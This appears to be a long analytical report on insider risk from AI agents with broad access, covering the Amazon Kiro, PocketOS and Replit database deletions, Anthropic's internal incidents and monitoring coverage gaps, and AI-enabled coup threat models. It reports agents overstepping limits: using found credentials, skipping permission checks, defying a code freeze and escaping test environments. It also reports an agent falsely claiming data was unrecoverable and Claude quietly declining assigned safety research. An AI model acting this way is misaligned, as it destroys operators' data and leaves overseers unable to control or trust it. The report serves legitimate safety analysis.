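Before AI agents, the clearest cases of people using their access to destroy things were deliberate. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and had no product to sell. They used investigative and court records, and interviews with investigators and the affected organisations.

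When the saboteurs were hired, 57% received system administrator access and 33% other privileged access. About 86% worked in technical jobs. In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer put the software that ran the company's production on a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

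But only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Most were former employees. Some used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created, and in 26% of cases the employer had not disabled a former employee's access. So the 90% figure describes the access people had when they joined, and a register of current administrators would have missed many of the saboteurs.

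The sample is biased. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and warn that organisations often keep such incidents quiet. They also left out cases where the main motive was money or stealing information, which might have involved more people in ordinary jobs. For sabotage, though, the pattern seems to have held up. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats*, a later handbook, describes the typical saboteurs as technical users with privileged access, such as system administrators, database administrators and programmers.

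These figures give the share of saboteurs who had privileged access, not the share of privileged users who become saboteurs, which is surely tiny. Access is also hard to separate from skill, because the people with the most access usually knew the most about the systems. An agent could supply some of that skill to a clerk with too many permissions, so technical staff might make up a smaller share of saboteurs in future.

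### Incidents by the operator's access

None of these measurements breaks down agent incidents by how much access the operator had. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. That shows incidents are common, but the figure doesn't distinguish between a clerk's agent and one belonging to the head of infrastructure. A researcher could try to sort a list of incidents, such as Oso's public registry, by the operator's role. But the list would not include the number of sessions that went well, which is needed to tell whether administrators' agents fail more often or their failures are just more likely to be reported.

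A proper study would record the operator's permissions, the number of sessions and the cost of each mishap, for administrators and ordinary staff at the same companies. It would also need to be large. At the invented company, administrators would together have an average of one mishap every ten years, so a researcher would need data from about 200 such companies to expect 20 in a single year.

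## What happened when agents ran with broad access at ordinary companies?

There is no data that breaks down incidents by the operator's level of access, so individual cases are the main evidence. Three became widely known between July 2025 and April 2026: one at Amazon, one at a small software company called PocketOS, and one involving an investor building an app on the coding platform Replit. In each case, an agent deleted a live system or its data without being asked to.

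### Amazon's Kiro outage

According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's story, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions.

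Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system, but Kiro did it in production. Engineers often describe a cloud system in a template and let software build it from that, which makes starting again routine. Last Week in AWS, an independent newsletter, describes what Kiro did as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, the AWS tool for building systems from templates.

The Financial Times reported that such a change would normally require a second person's approval, but that the engineers involved didn't need it. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, which suggests that somebody either approved the action or had configured Kiro not to request authorisation.

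Amazon said in a public post that the disruption affected only one service in one of its 39 geographic regions. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, and the region was in mainland China. The company received no customer enquiries about the disruption.

In the same post, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A typo did cause a much larger AWS outage in 2017, which created problems for many companies that ran their services on AWS (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). That shows people can cause outages without an agent, but it doesn't show how often an engineer working by hand would have deleted Cost Explorer to fix it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common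 with AI tools, but it gave no counts.

Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous employees. But their accounts are mostly compatible. The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose it from the actions those permissions allowed.

The Financial Times also reported that another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, had played a part in a second outage. Amazon disputed this report too, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

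After the December outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Decoder considers this hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. I think the two can be consistent, because a second reviewer is also a sensible response to a person having too much access.

### The reported rule for junior engineers

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had a series of outages, and the Financial Times obtained an internal email about them from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the initial report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change.

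Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a second public post, it also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

But Amazon seems to have tightened its rules in another way. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems would need two reviewers and would have to document the change in an internal approval tool. The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial if it covers all changes to those systems, whoever makes them and whether or not they used AI. The sign-off rule may have been a proposal that never took effect, or the early reports may have misdescribed the reset.

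The two rules target different risks. Requiring senior sign-off for juniors makes sense if inexperienced people are more likely to accept a bad suggestion from an AI tool, but it would not stop a senior engineer's agent from deleting a production system. A rule based on the system being changed covers senior engineers too, and concentrates review where a mistake would do the most damage.

The outages give some support to the second approach. NDTV reports that an outage on 2 March, which Q helped trigger, led to about 120,000 lost orders. Another on 5 March led to 6.3 million, after someone deployed a production change without formal documentation and approval. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that was the 2 March outage, then the 5 March outage did not involve AI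 tools and led to about 50 times as many lost orders.

It is less clear how much Amazon's own managers blamed AI. A document prepared for the meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times report described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The deletion could have been meant to protect the company's AI products or to correct a mistake.

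### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. Its founder and chief executive, Jeremy Crane, was the operator and was monitoring the agent at the time, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

On a Friday in April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and that volume held the production database. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports Crane's estimate that the deletion took about nine seconds, so watching the agent was little protection.

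The agent searched for a token and used one it found in an unrelated file, not a login that Crane had given it for the task. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, quotes the post at length.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the broadest scope available. It covered everything in the account, across every workspace the account belonged to, so the agent could have done considerably more damage. Abdelwahab says that a suitable narrower scope existed but that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious.

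A narrower token might not have helped. The Daily WTF went through the process of creating one and found that the narrowest kind could still do anything within a single environment, so a token for changing the production system's domains could also have deleted its database. PocketOS needed to limit the token to domains or keep it somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

The deletion also took effect immediately, because Railway gave users 48 hours to change their mind only when they deleted a volume through its website, not when a program sent the request directly. Crane argued that destructive requests should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as sufficient proof that the sender intends the request. That convention worked tolerably when scripts written for the purpose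 sent the requests, but it works less well when an agent can find a credential and decide for itself how to use it.

The deletion also removed the backups stored with the volume, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Its customers had about 30 hours of disruption. But Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company restored the data within 30 minutes of his team connecting with Crane. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

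### Replit

Jason Lemkin, the operator in the third case, is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an app for it by "vibe coding", or describing what you want and letting an agent write the code. SaaStr says he was trying to build the app without a developer.

Lemkin had built the app and its database entirely on Replit, so the agent had access through the platform and didn't need to search for a key. After nine days of work, it deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had told it to make no further changes.

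This code freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the agent, with nothing in the platform to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, blamed the platform. In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, he wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Replit did recover it, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that would also reverse changes to the database. An experienced engineer might have checked the documentation before believing the agent.

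SaaStr says a new release a few days later addressed many of the problems. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

### Seniority, access or judgement?

One way to compare the causes is to change one thing at a time and ask whether the deletion would still have happened.

All three deletions could have happened in the same way if the operator had been more junior but had the same access. At PocketOS, the token was apparently stored with the company's code, so an agent run by a new employee with a copy of that code could have found it as easily as the founder's agent did. At Amazon, the engineer's permissions were broader than the company expected, so their job title would have been a poor guide to what their agent could do.

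In all three cases, the agent had more access than its task required. Amazon said that correct permissions would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage. A token limited to domains would have protected PocketOS's database, and giving the agent access only to a test database would have protected Lemkin's.

Better judgement by the agent would probably have been enough too. If each agent had asked before deleting anything, Crane and Lemkin would very likely have refused. The Amazon engineer might have agreed, if they also thought rebuilding was the right fix.

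Excessive access and bad judgement were both necessary for the failures, at least at PocketOS and Replit, and the blame can't be divided precisely between them. I roughly think access mattered most at Amazon, where engineers had let the agent make changes and rebuilding was a recognisable way to make them. At PocketOS, I think the token mattered only slightly more than the agent's judgement, because the agent also went looking for a credential nobody had given it and used it without checking what it would delete. At Replit, the model's judgement seems the largest factor on the operator's side, since Lemkin had given a clear instruction and the agent broke it. Masad's answer, that the platform should have made this impossible, is still more useful for preventing a repeat.

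PocketOS had also given its agent written instructions. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quotes Crane as saying that the project had "explicit safety rules" and that these failed along with Cursor's own safeguards. One rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in *git*, the system that tracks versions of the code. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a disk at a hosting company, although anyone reading it would understand its purpose. Unlike a token without permission to delete disks, such a rule works only if the agent applies it sensibly.

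### When everyone is an administrator

At Amazon, high-privilege users are a distinct group, because most employees can't delete part of AWS. The distinction is much weaker at a very small company. If five people share one hosting account and a folder of code with the keys in it, all five are administrators in practice, so saying that the risk lies with administrators doesn't help anyone decide whom to watch.

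Crane still fits the definition, since rental companies across the United States depended on the database. But his agent was dangerous because of a token in a file, and anyone who ran an agent in the same folder would have faced the same danger. Small companies should probably focus less on which people are senior than on which keys can destroy something important and which agents can read them.

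Lemkin's case also shows that a user can have broad access without matching expertise, since he had full control of a live database and was working without a developer. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through agents, and that their experience varies much more than the platform's designers had assumed. The high-privilege user in the original argument is a system administrator with years of training. If agents let more people run their own live systems, there will be more high-privilege users, and a growing share of them will be novices. Each may be able to do far less damage than an AWS engineer, so this doesn't show that most of the total risk has moved to them, but counting only the administrators at large companies would miss some of it.

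### Why these cases can't give rates

Three cases in which the operator had broad access are weak evidence that such operators cause most of the trouble. We would expect to hear about such cases even if these operators caused very little of it, because a deleted production database is more likely to make the news than a clerk's ruined spreadsheet.

This effect could be very large. Over ten years, 1,000 companies like the invented one described earlier would have about 18,000 mishaps from ordinary staff and 1,000 from administrators. If the press covered one in ten of the administrators' mishaps and one in 10,000 of the others, it would publish roughly 100 stories involving administrators and two involving ordinary staff. Administrators would account for 98% of the stories and 5% of the mishaps (leaving developers out of both).

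Coverage depends on who is talking as well as on how much money was lost, so the stories may not be a fair guide to where the losses occur. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin already had an audience as an investor. The Cost Explorer outage did so little damage that it might never have become public if Amazon employees hadn't spoken to a newspaper.

Like any list of incidents, this one also doesn't count the harmless sessions. Three deletions could mean a low rate if agents have run very many sessions with broad access, but companies may have kept many similar deletions quiet.

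The details are unreliable too. Fortune called Lemkin's project a software engineer's experiment, while SaaStr stressed that it had no developer, so a researcher sorting incidents by the operator's role could easily misclassify it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

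The agents' own explanations are weaker evidence still. Crane presented the text Cursor produced afterwards as a confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible answer from the text in its context, which in this case included the rules and the user's angry messages. I think this warning is right, even though such explanations may sometimes be accurate. The command log shows what the agent did, but the confession doesn't establish why it did it. Nor does the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" establish why that agent acted as it did.

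The famous cases may make recovery look easier than it usually is. A customer who ran a children's science education business asked for the same kind of rescue PocketOS had received, in a Railway support forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command run inside the database had deleted the customer's data, and the reply called these "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with the database password could run the same command, and a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes wouldn't undo it.

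## What has gone wrong, and what could, inside AI laboratories?

At PocketOS and Replit, the hosting companies recovered the deleted data, and the damage in each case was limited to one business and its customers. An AI laboratory can lose a database in the same way, but some of its staff can also copy or alter models that millions of people use. A mistake or a crime there may therefore harm many more people and be harder to undo.

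Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks from its models and includes a section on the company's own safety failures. Anthropic may be no worse than its competitors, but more willing to publish.

### What laboratory staff can reach

The model weights are the obvious target because anyone who copies them can run the model without the laboratory's filters or monitoring, and the laboratory can't take them back. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic protects the weights with ten controls, including two-person approval for access, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. Because the weights are very large files, this limit makes them slow to steal.

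Staff who work on training can change how the next model behaves for everyone. They choose the training data and the rewards, which are the scores that tell a model during training how well it did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of two accidents that give a sense of this power:

- A dataset was supposed to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. A bug meant that it also taught the bad behaviour. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point.
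- A filter was supposed to keep out a collection of transcripts in which models fake good behaviour. It had the wrong settings for several generations of models, and nobody noticed.

Anthropic doesn't blame an agent for either accident, but an agent with permission to edit training data could make the same kind of mistake. The second accident went unnoticed long enough to affect models that Anthropic had already released.

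Laboratory staff also get models that nobody else has. The August report disclosed one called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Mowshowitz reports that, on a test built from problems Anthropic's researchers had once had to diagnose, Model 2 found the cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic offered to outsiders at the time.

Some staff can run models with the safeguards removed. There are good reasons for this, since a laboratory can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses both the ordinary Claude Opus 4.6 and a version that refuses less often.

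An engineer who maintains the monitoring system may be able to change which sessions it covers, and could then hide an agent's actions without special access to the systems the agent is using.

Agents already work in many of these areas. Anthropic wrote in a February report that it was using Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, with and without a human operator. It normally deploys a model internally before releasing it, so its staff are the first to find out how the model behaves with real access. Anthropic also judged in the report that AI systems could quite plausibly do very serious damage if they routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

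By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it had considered unacceptable a year earlier. The company explained that agents can now do work that used to take a person or a whole team, so withholding access means losing more useful work than before. Taking down an internal service is far less serious than copying the weights, but the change shows how much a laboratory's idea of acceptable access can shift.

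### The agents that deleted the jobs

Section 5.2.5 of the August report describes an accident with an employee's agents at Anthropic. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources, and the task involved starting more agents. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the main agent to start the new agents with *dangerously-skip-permissions*, an option that turns off the usual permission checks. One of the new agents then deleted a large number of jobs, the computations that people run on a cluster.

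Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring didn't cover the employee or the new agents. Anthropic found out what had happened because the jobs had disappeared.

Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, because people working on a cluster routinely clear up old jobs and can easily pick the wrong ones. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. In the PocketOS case, there was at least a log from the agent, although its meaning was open to dispute.

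If the agents had been able to delete only the jobs they had started, the mistake would have harmed no one else. If the permission checks had been on, they might have stopped it. Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Monitoring would probably have made less difference, because Anthropic's monitors read transcripts after the event. It would have helped the company work out what had happened, and perhaps notice sooner that the agents were running without checks.

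The case supports the worry about high-privilege users, since most people at most companies have no access to a cluster like this one. But the accident also depended on a gap in the monitoring and on forgotten instructions, and a review of the employee's permissions would not have revealed either. The employee may not have known that the new agents would run without checks.

The damage was probably modest. Deleted jobs waste computer time and delay research, but people can usually run them again. It is more worrying that the deletions were what revealed the agents' behavior. If the agents had instead copied or altered something sensitive, Anthropic might not have found out.

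### How much the monitoring covers

Anthropic has two sets of monitors for its staff's use of its models. One checks only the model's output, and the other also checks the prompts. The security blog and Mowshowitz both describe how much each set covers. "Agent programs" are the software around the model.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output only | All |
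| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions in the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These figures apply to most internal users, but not to the employee on the cluster. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 records a week. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly 185, but that in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the genuine problems.

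Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the system's monitoring, which it describes only in the unredacted report. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic considers none of the new weaknesses as severe as those it already knew about. Mowshowitz points out that this isn't very comforting.

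*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the policy institute GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't tell how well such monitoring works at either Anthropic or OpenAI. GovAI objects that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. The second-stage figures that Mowshowitz cites seem to answer part of this objection. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees have flagged independently, but GovAI objects that this would mean little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

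The sampling rates in the table depend on the type of traffic and hardly at all on what the operator can access. An agent that tidies a test folder and one that manages jobs on a sensitive cluster could both be sampled at 25%. If only a few people use the most sensitive clusters, monitoring all of their agents should take relatively few resources. Anthropic said in August that it did not yet cover everyone on those clusters but was working on it.

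### A label that switched off the filters

A much larger failure at Anthropic involved people with very little privilege. The company runs classifiers, separate models that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

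The cause was a label meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording what it would have blocked, so no reviewer saw a warning. About 50,000 people had this unblocked access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with no screening that could have stopped even the less resourceful attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

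Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people were supposed to look for harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

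These contractors weren't high-privilege users, since most of them could only talk to a model. They had an exemption, which is easy to confuse with a permission. A permission lets an account take an action, while an exemption removes a check on actions the account can already take. A company may be able to list everyone's permissions from their accounts, but an exemption can sit in the settings of a filter that nobody thinks of as access control. Reducing the number of administrators at Anthropic would not have turned the contractors' filters back on.

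Exempting a large group of contractors from a model's filters can also be dangerous even if each contractor poses little risk. If one person in 100,000 would misuse an unfiltered model (an invented figure), there is about a 39% chance that a group of 50,000 contains at least one such person. The employee on the cluster was exempt from monitoring and also had access to sensitive resources, which is worse than having either alone.

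The Next Web describes another incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't reach the weights or any customer data.

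The Next Web adds that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Even Anthropic's list is incomplete. Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft of the August report, and Claude objected that the public version leaves out an incident it considered among the most informative about how the models behave.

### The evaluation incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

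The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

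In Anthropic's four incidents, a misconfigured test environment built by an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal for such tests. No administrator's account was responsible. The relevant power was the ability to run a less protected model, which some people outside the laboratory also have. The victims were outsiders too, so an estimate of blast radius that covered only the laboratory's own systems would have left them out.

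Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", though it said its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions.

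This rating doesn't seem to cover accidents like the one on the cluster. In February, Anthropic's definition of the threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but by August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded honest mistakes. If the agent on the cluster deleted the wrong jobs by mistake, the rating leaves out the sort of harm one would most expect from a high-privilege user's agent.

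### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic started a company-wide security effort in April, before any of these disclosures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because staff were running so many autonomous agents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

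One result was that fewer accounts, both human and automated, had standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This means that fewer agents start out with such access and attackers have fewer accounts worth stealing, although the accounts that keep their access can still do as much damage as before. Including automated accounts matters because a laboratory could otherwise remove access from its engineers but leave it with their agents' service accounts.

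Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. This would help against an agent that tried to send data out, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection. It would not have prevented the job deletions, which required no outgoing traffic.

Three other changes deal more directly with staff who run agents:

- The most autonomous internal agents now run in a sandbox or under a classifier that can block their actions.
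- Since the summer, monitoring covers most of the internal agent use that it had previously missed.
- Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from *accidentally* running agents with weaker protections.

The third change is well suited to the accident on the cluster, where old instructions had removed the protections, apparently without anyone deciding to remove them. It may be less effective against an employee who removes protections on purpose.

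Anthropic also reviews a new model before staff can use it. It first deployed Model 2 on a limited basis, in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among key people, and relies on evidence from earlier versions of the model. That is a weakness if agents get their most dangerous access through staff use.

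OpenAI has made similar changes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviewing a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A halt that takes effect thirty-five seconds after somebody orders it is fast enough for an agent that works for hours, but PocketOS lost its database in about nine seconds. At Anthropic, nobody would have known to order a halt until the jobs had disappeared. A central halt is probably most useful for limiting a problem that someone has already spotted, especially if one agent has started many others and the operator has lost track of them.

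### When the operator means harm

A malicious insider would look for the things these reforms try to remove, such as an unmonitored account and a model that doesn't refuse. Insiders sabotaged their employers long before AI agents existed, and many had administrator access. Agents might change what a small group of insiders can achieve.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the claim that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems can do the same work, far fewer people are needed, and an important check on the plotters disappears.

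A plot is more likely to be exposed when more people are involved. If each person independently has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.5% with 50 people and about 73% with three. Real plotters choose accomplices they trust, so these figures aren't realistic, but the trend is right.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI could make a seizure of power easier, and each corresponds to a kind of access that some laboratory staff have:

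- **AI systems could be loyal to particular leaders.** Someone who can remove a model's safeguards, or retrain it, could get a workforce that doesn't object to illegal orders.
- **AI systems could have secret loyalties.** Someone who controls the training data could build in a hidden allegiance, which might then spread to every army or ministry that uses the model.
- **A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.** The leaders of a laboratory could use an unreleased model to plan, persuade or hack while everyone else has something weaker.

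Control over the monitoring would help with all three, because it would let the plotters hide what they were doing.

AI systems might refuse to help with a coup, and they do sometimes hold back from work at Anthropic. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and the researchers realised this only three days later, when someone read through the notebook. Anthropic treated it as a safety failure, since it needs models that do safety research properly. But an AI system that balks at a disturbing request could also help prevent a coup, as a reluctant official could.

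This protection is weaker than it looks because an insider may be able to switch to a version of the model that refuses less, which isn't possible with a reluctant colleague. Any one of a thousand human accomplices could make a plot fail. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so if one agrees to help, the others probably will too. Davidson and colleagues therefore want laboratories to train models to refuse to help with such plots, whoever asks, to check models for hidden loyalties, and to restrict access to versions that will do anything they are asked.

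Another reply is that other people will have powerful AI too. A laboratory's leaders could do little with an unreleased model if competitors and governments had models nearly as capable. Model 2 scores only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz equates that to about a month of progress, though he suspects this understates the gap. A lead that small doesn't look like enough to overpower a state. There is more reason to worry if AI begins to improve itself quickly and one laboratory pulls far ahead.

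Controlling a laboratory would also not give the plotters control of a country, because they would still have to deal with courts, police and armed forces made up of people. Davidson and colleagues worry so much about secret loyalties because they expect armed forces to hand more of their work to AI. Whether people in these institutions remain an obstacle depends on how much of that work they still do, and on whether the buyers of military AI can check the systems they buy.

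Agents can read far more logs than a security team can, so they might also make it easier to catch insiders, but only if the suspects don't control those agents.

For now, the argument seems more convincing for smaller crimes than for seizing state power. Stealing model weights or tampering with a training run might once have required several specialists, but an insider with good agents may soon be able to do either alone. Seizing state power requires a large technical lead and a government that already depends on AI, and it is hard to say how likely that combination is.

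### The changes to Grok's instructions

One insider can already affect many people without using an agent. This happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both cases involved the system prompt, the written instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before every conversation.

In February, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that early on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

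These accounts come from xAI, which had reason to blame individual employees. If they are accurate, one person could bypass the review process and change what Grok told everyone who used it on X. After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing its prompts and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

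An agent would have added almost nothing here, because editing a few lines of text required access but no particular skill. xAI was also fairly lucky that the changes were easy to discover. In February a user could get Grok to reveal the instruction, and in May the answers were so strange that people noticed within hours. A subtler bias introduced through the training data would leave no instruction to find, and could last until the company replaced the model.

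### What Anthropic's policy says about insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks and makes recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation, according to Mowshowitz's summary of version 3.4, is that the theft of model weights shouldn't significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access".

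Anthropic doesn't meet this standard. It designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, which it says no leading AI developer can yet stop. So even a company with two-person approval for its weights doesn't claim to be safe from its own most capable staff. The size of the gap is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic has redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

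The policy also sets goals for Anthropic to reach before AI can greatly speed up AI research. One is an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic keeps central logs of all critical development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. The policy counts both people and AI systems as insiders, which makes sense when the two can share an account.

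A system like this would have recorded what happened on the cluster, if it covered every employee. It would also create a new group of high-privilege users, because anyone who can edit the logs or decide whose work the AI searches could hide almost anything else.

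## Are ordinary users the greater danger?

Most of Anthropic's contractors could only talk to a model, but the missing filters still made them a concern. At an ordinary company, too, people with few privileges might be more dangerous than administrators. They may not recognize when an agent is about to do something harmful. They may also be able to instruct an agent that has far more access than they do, so they could cause more damage than their own permissions suggest.

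### What an expert can judge

Claude Code could originally read files freely, but the user had to approve each edit, shell command and network request. Anthropic considered this workable because the average user is a developer who can read shell commands and knows which ones delete things. It doesn't expect the same of the office workers who use Claude Cowork. One of Anthropic's examples is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" from the current folder and all the folders inside it. A developer can work that out in a few seconds and check whether any of those files matter, but most other people would have to guess.

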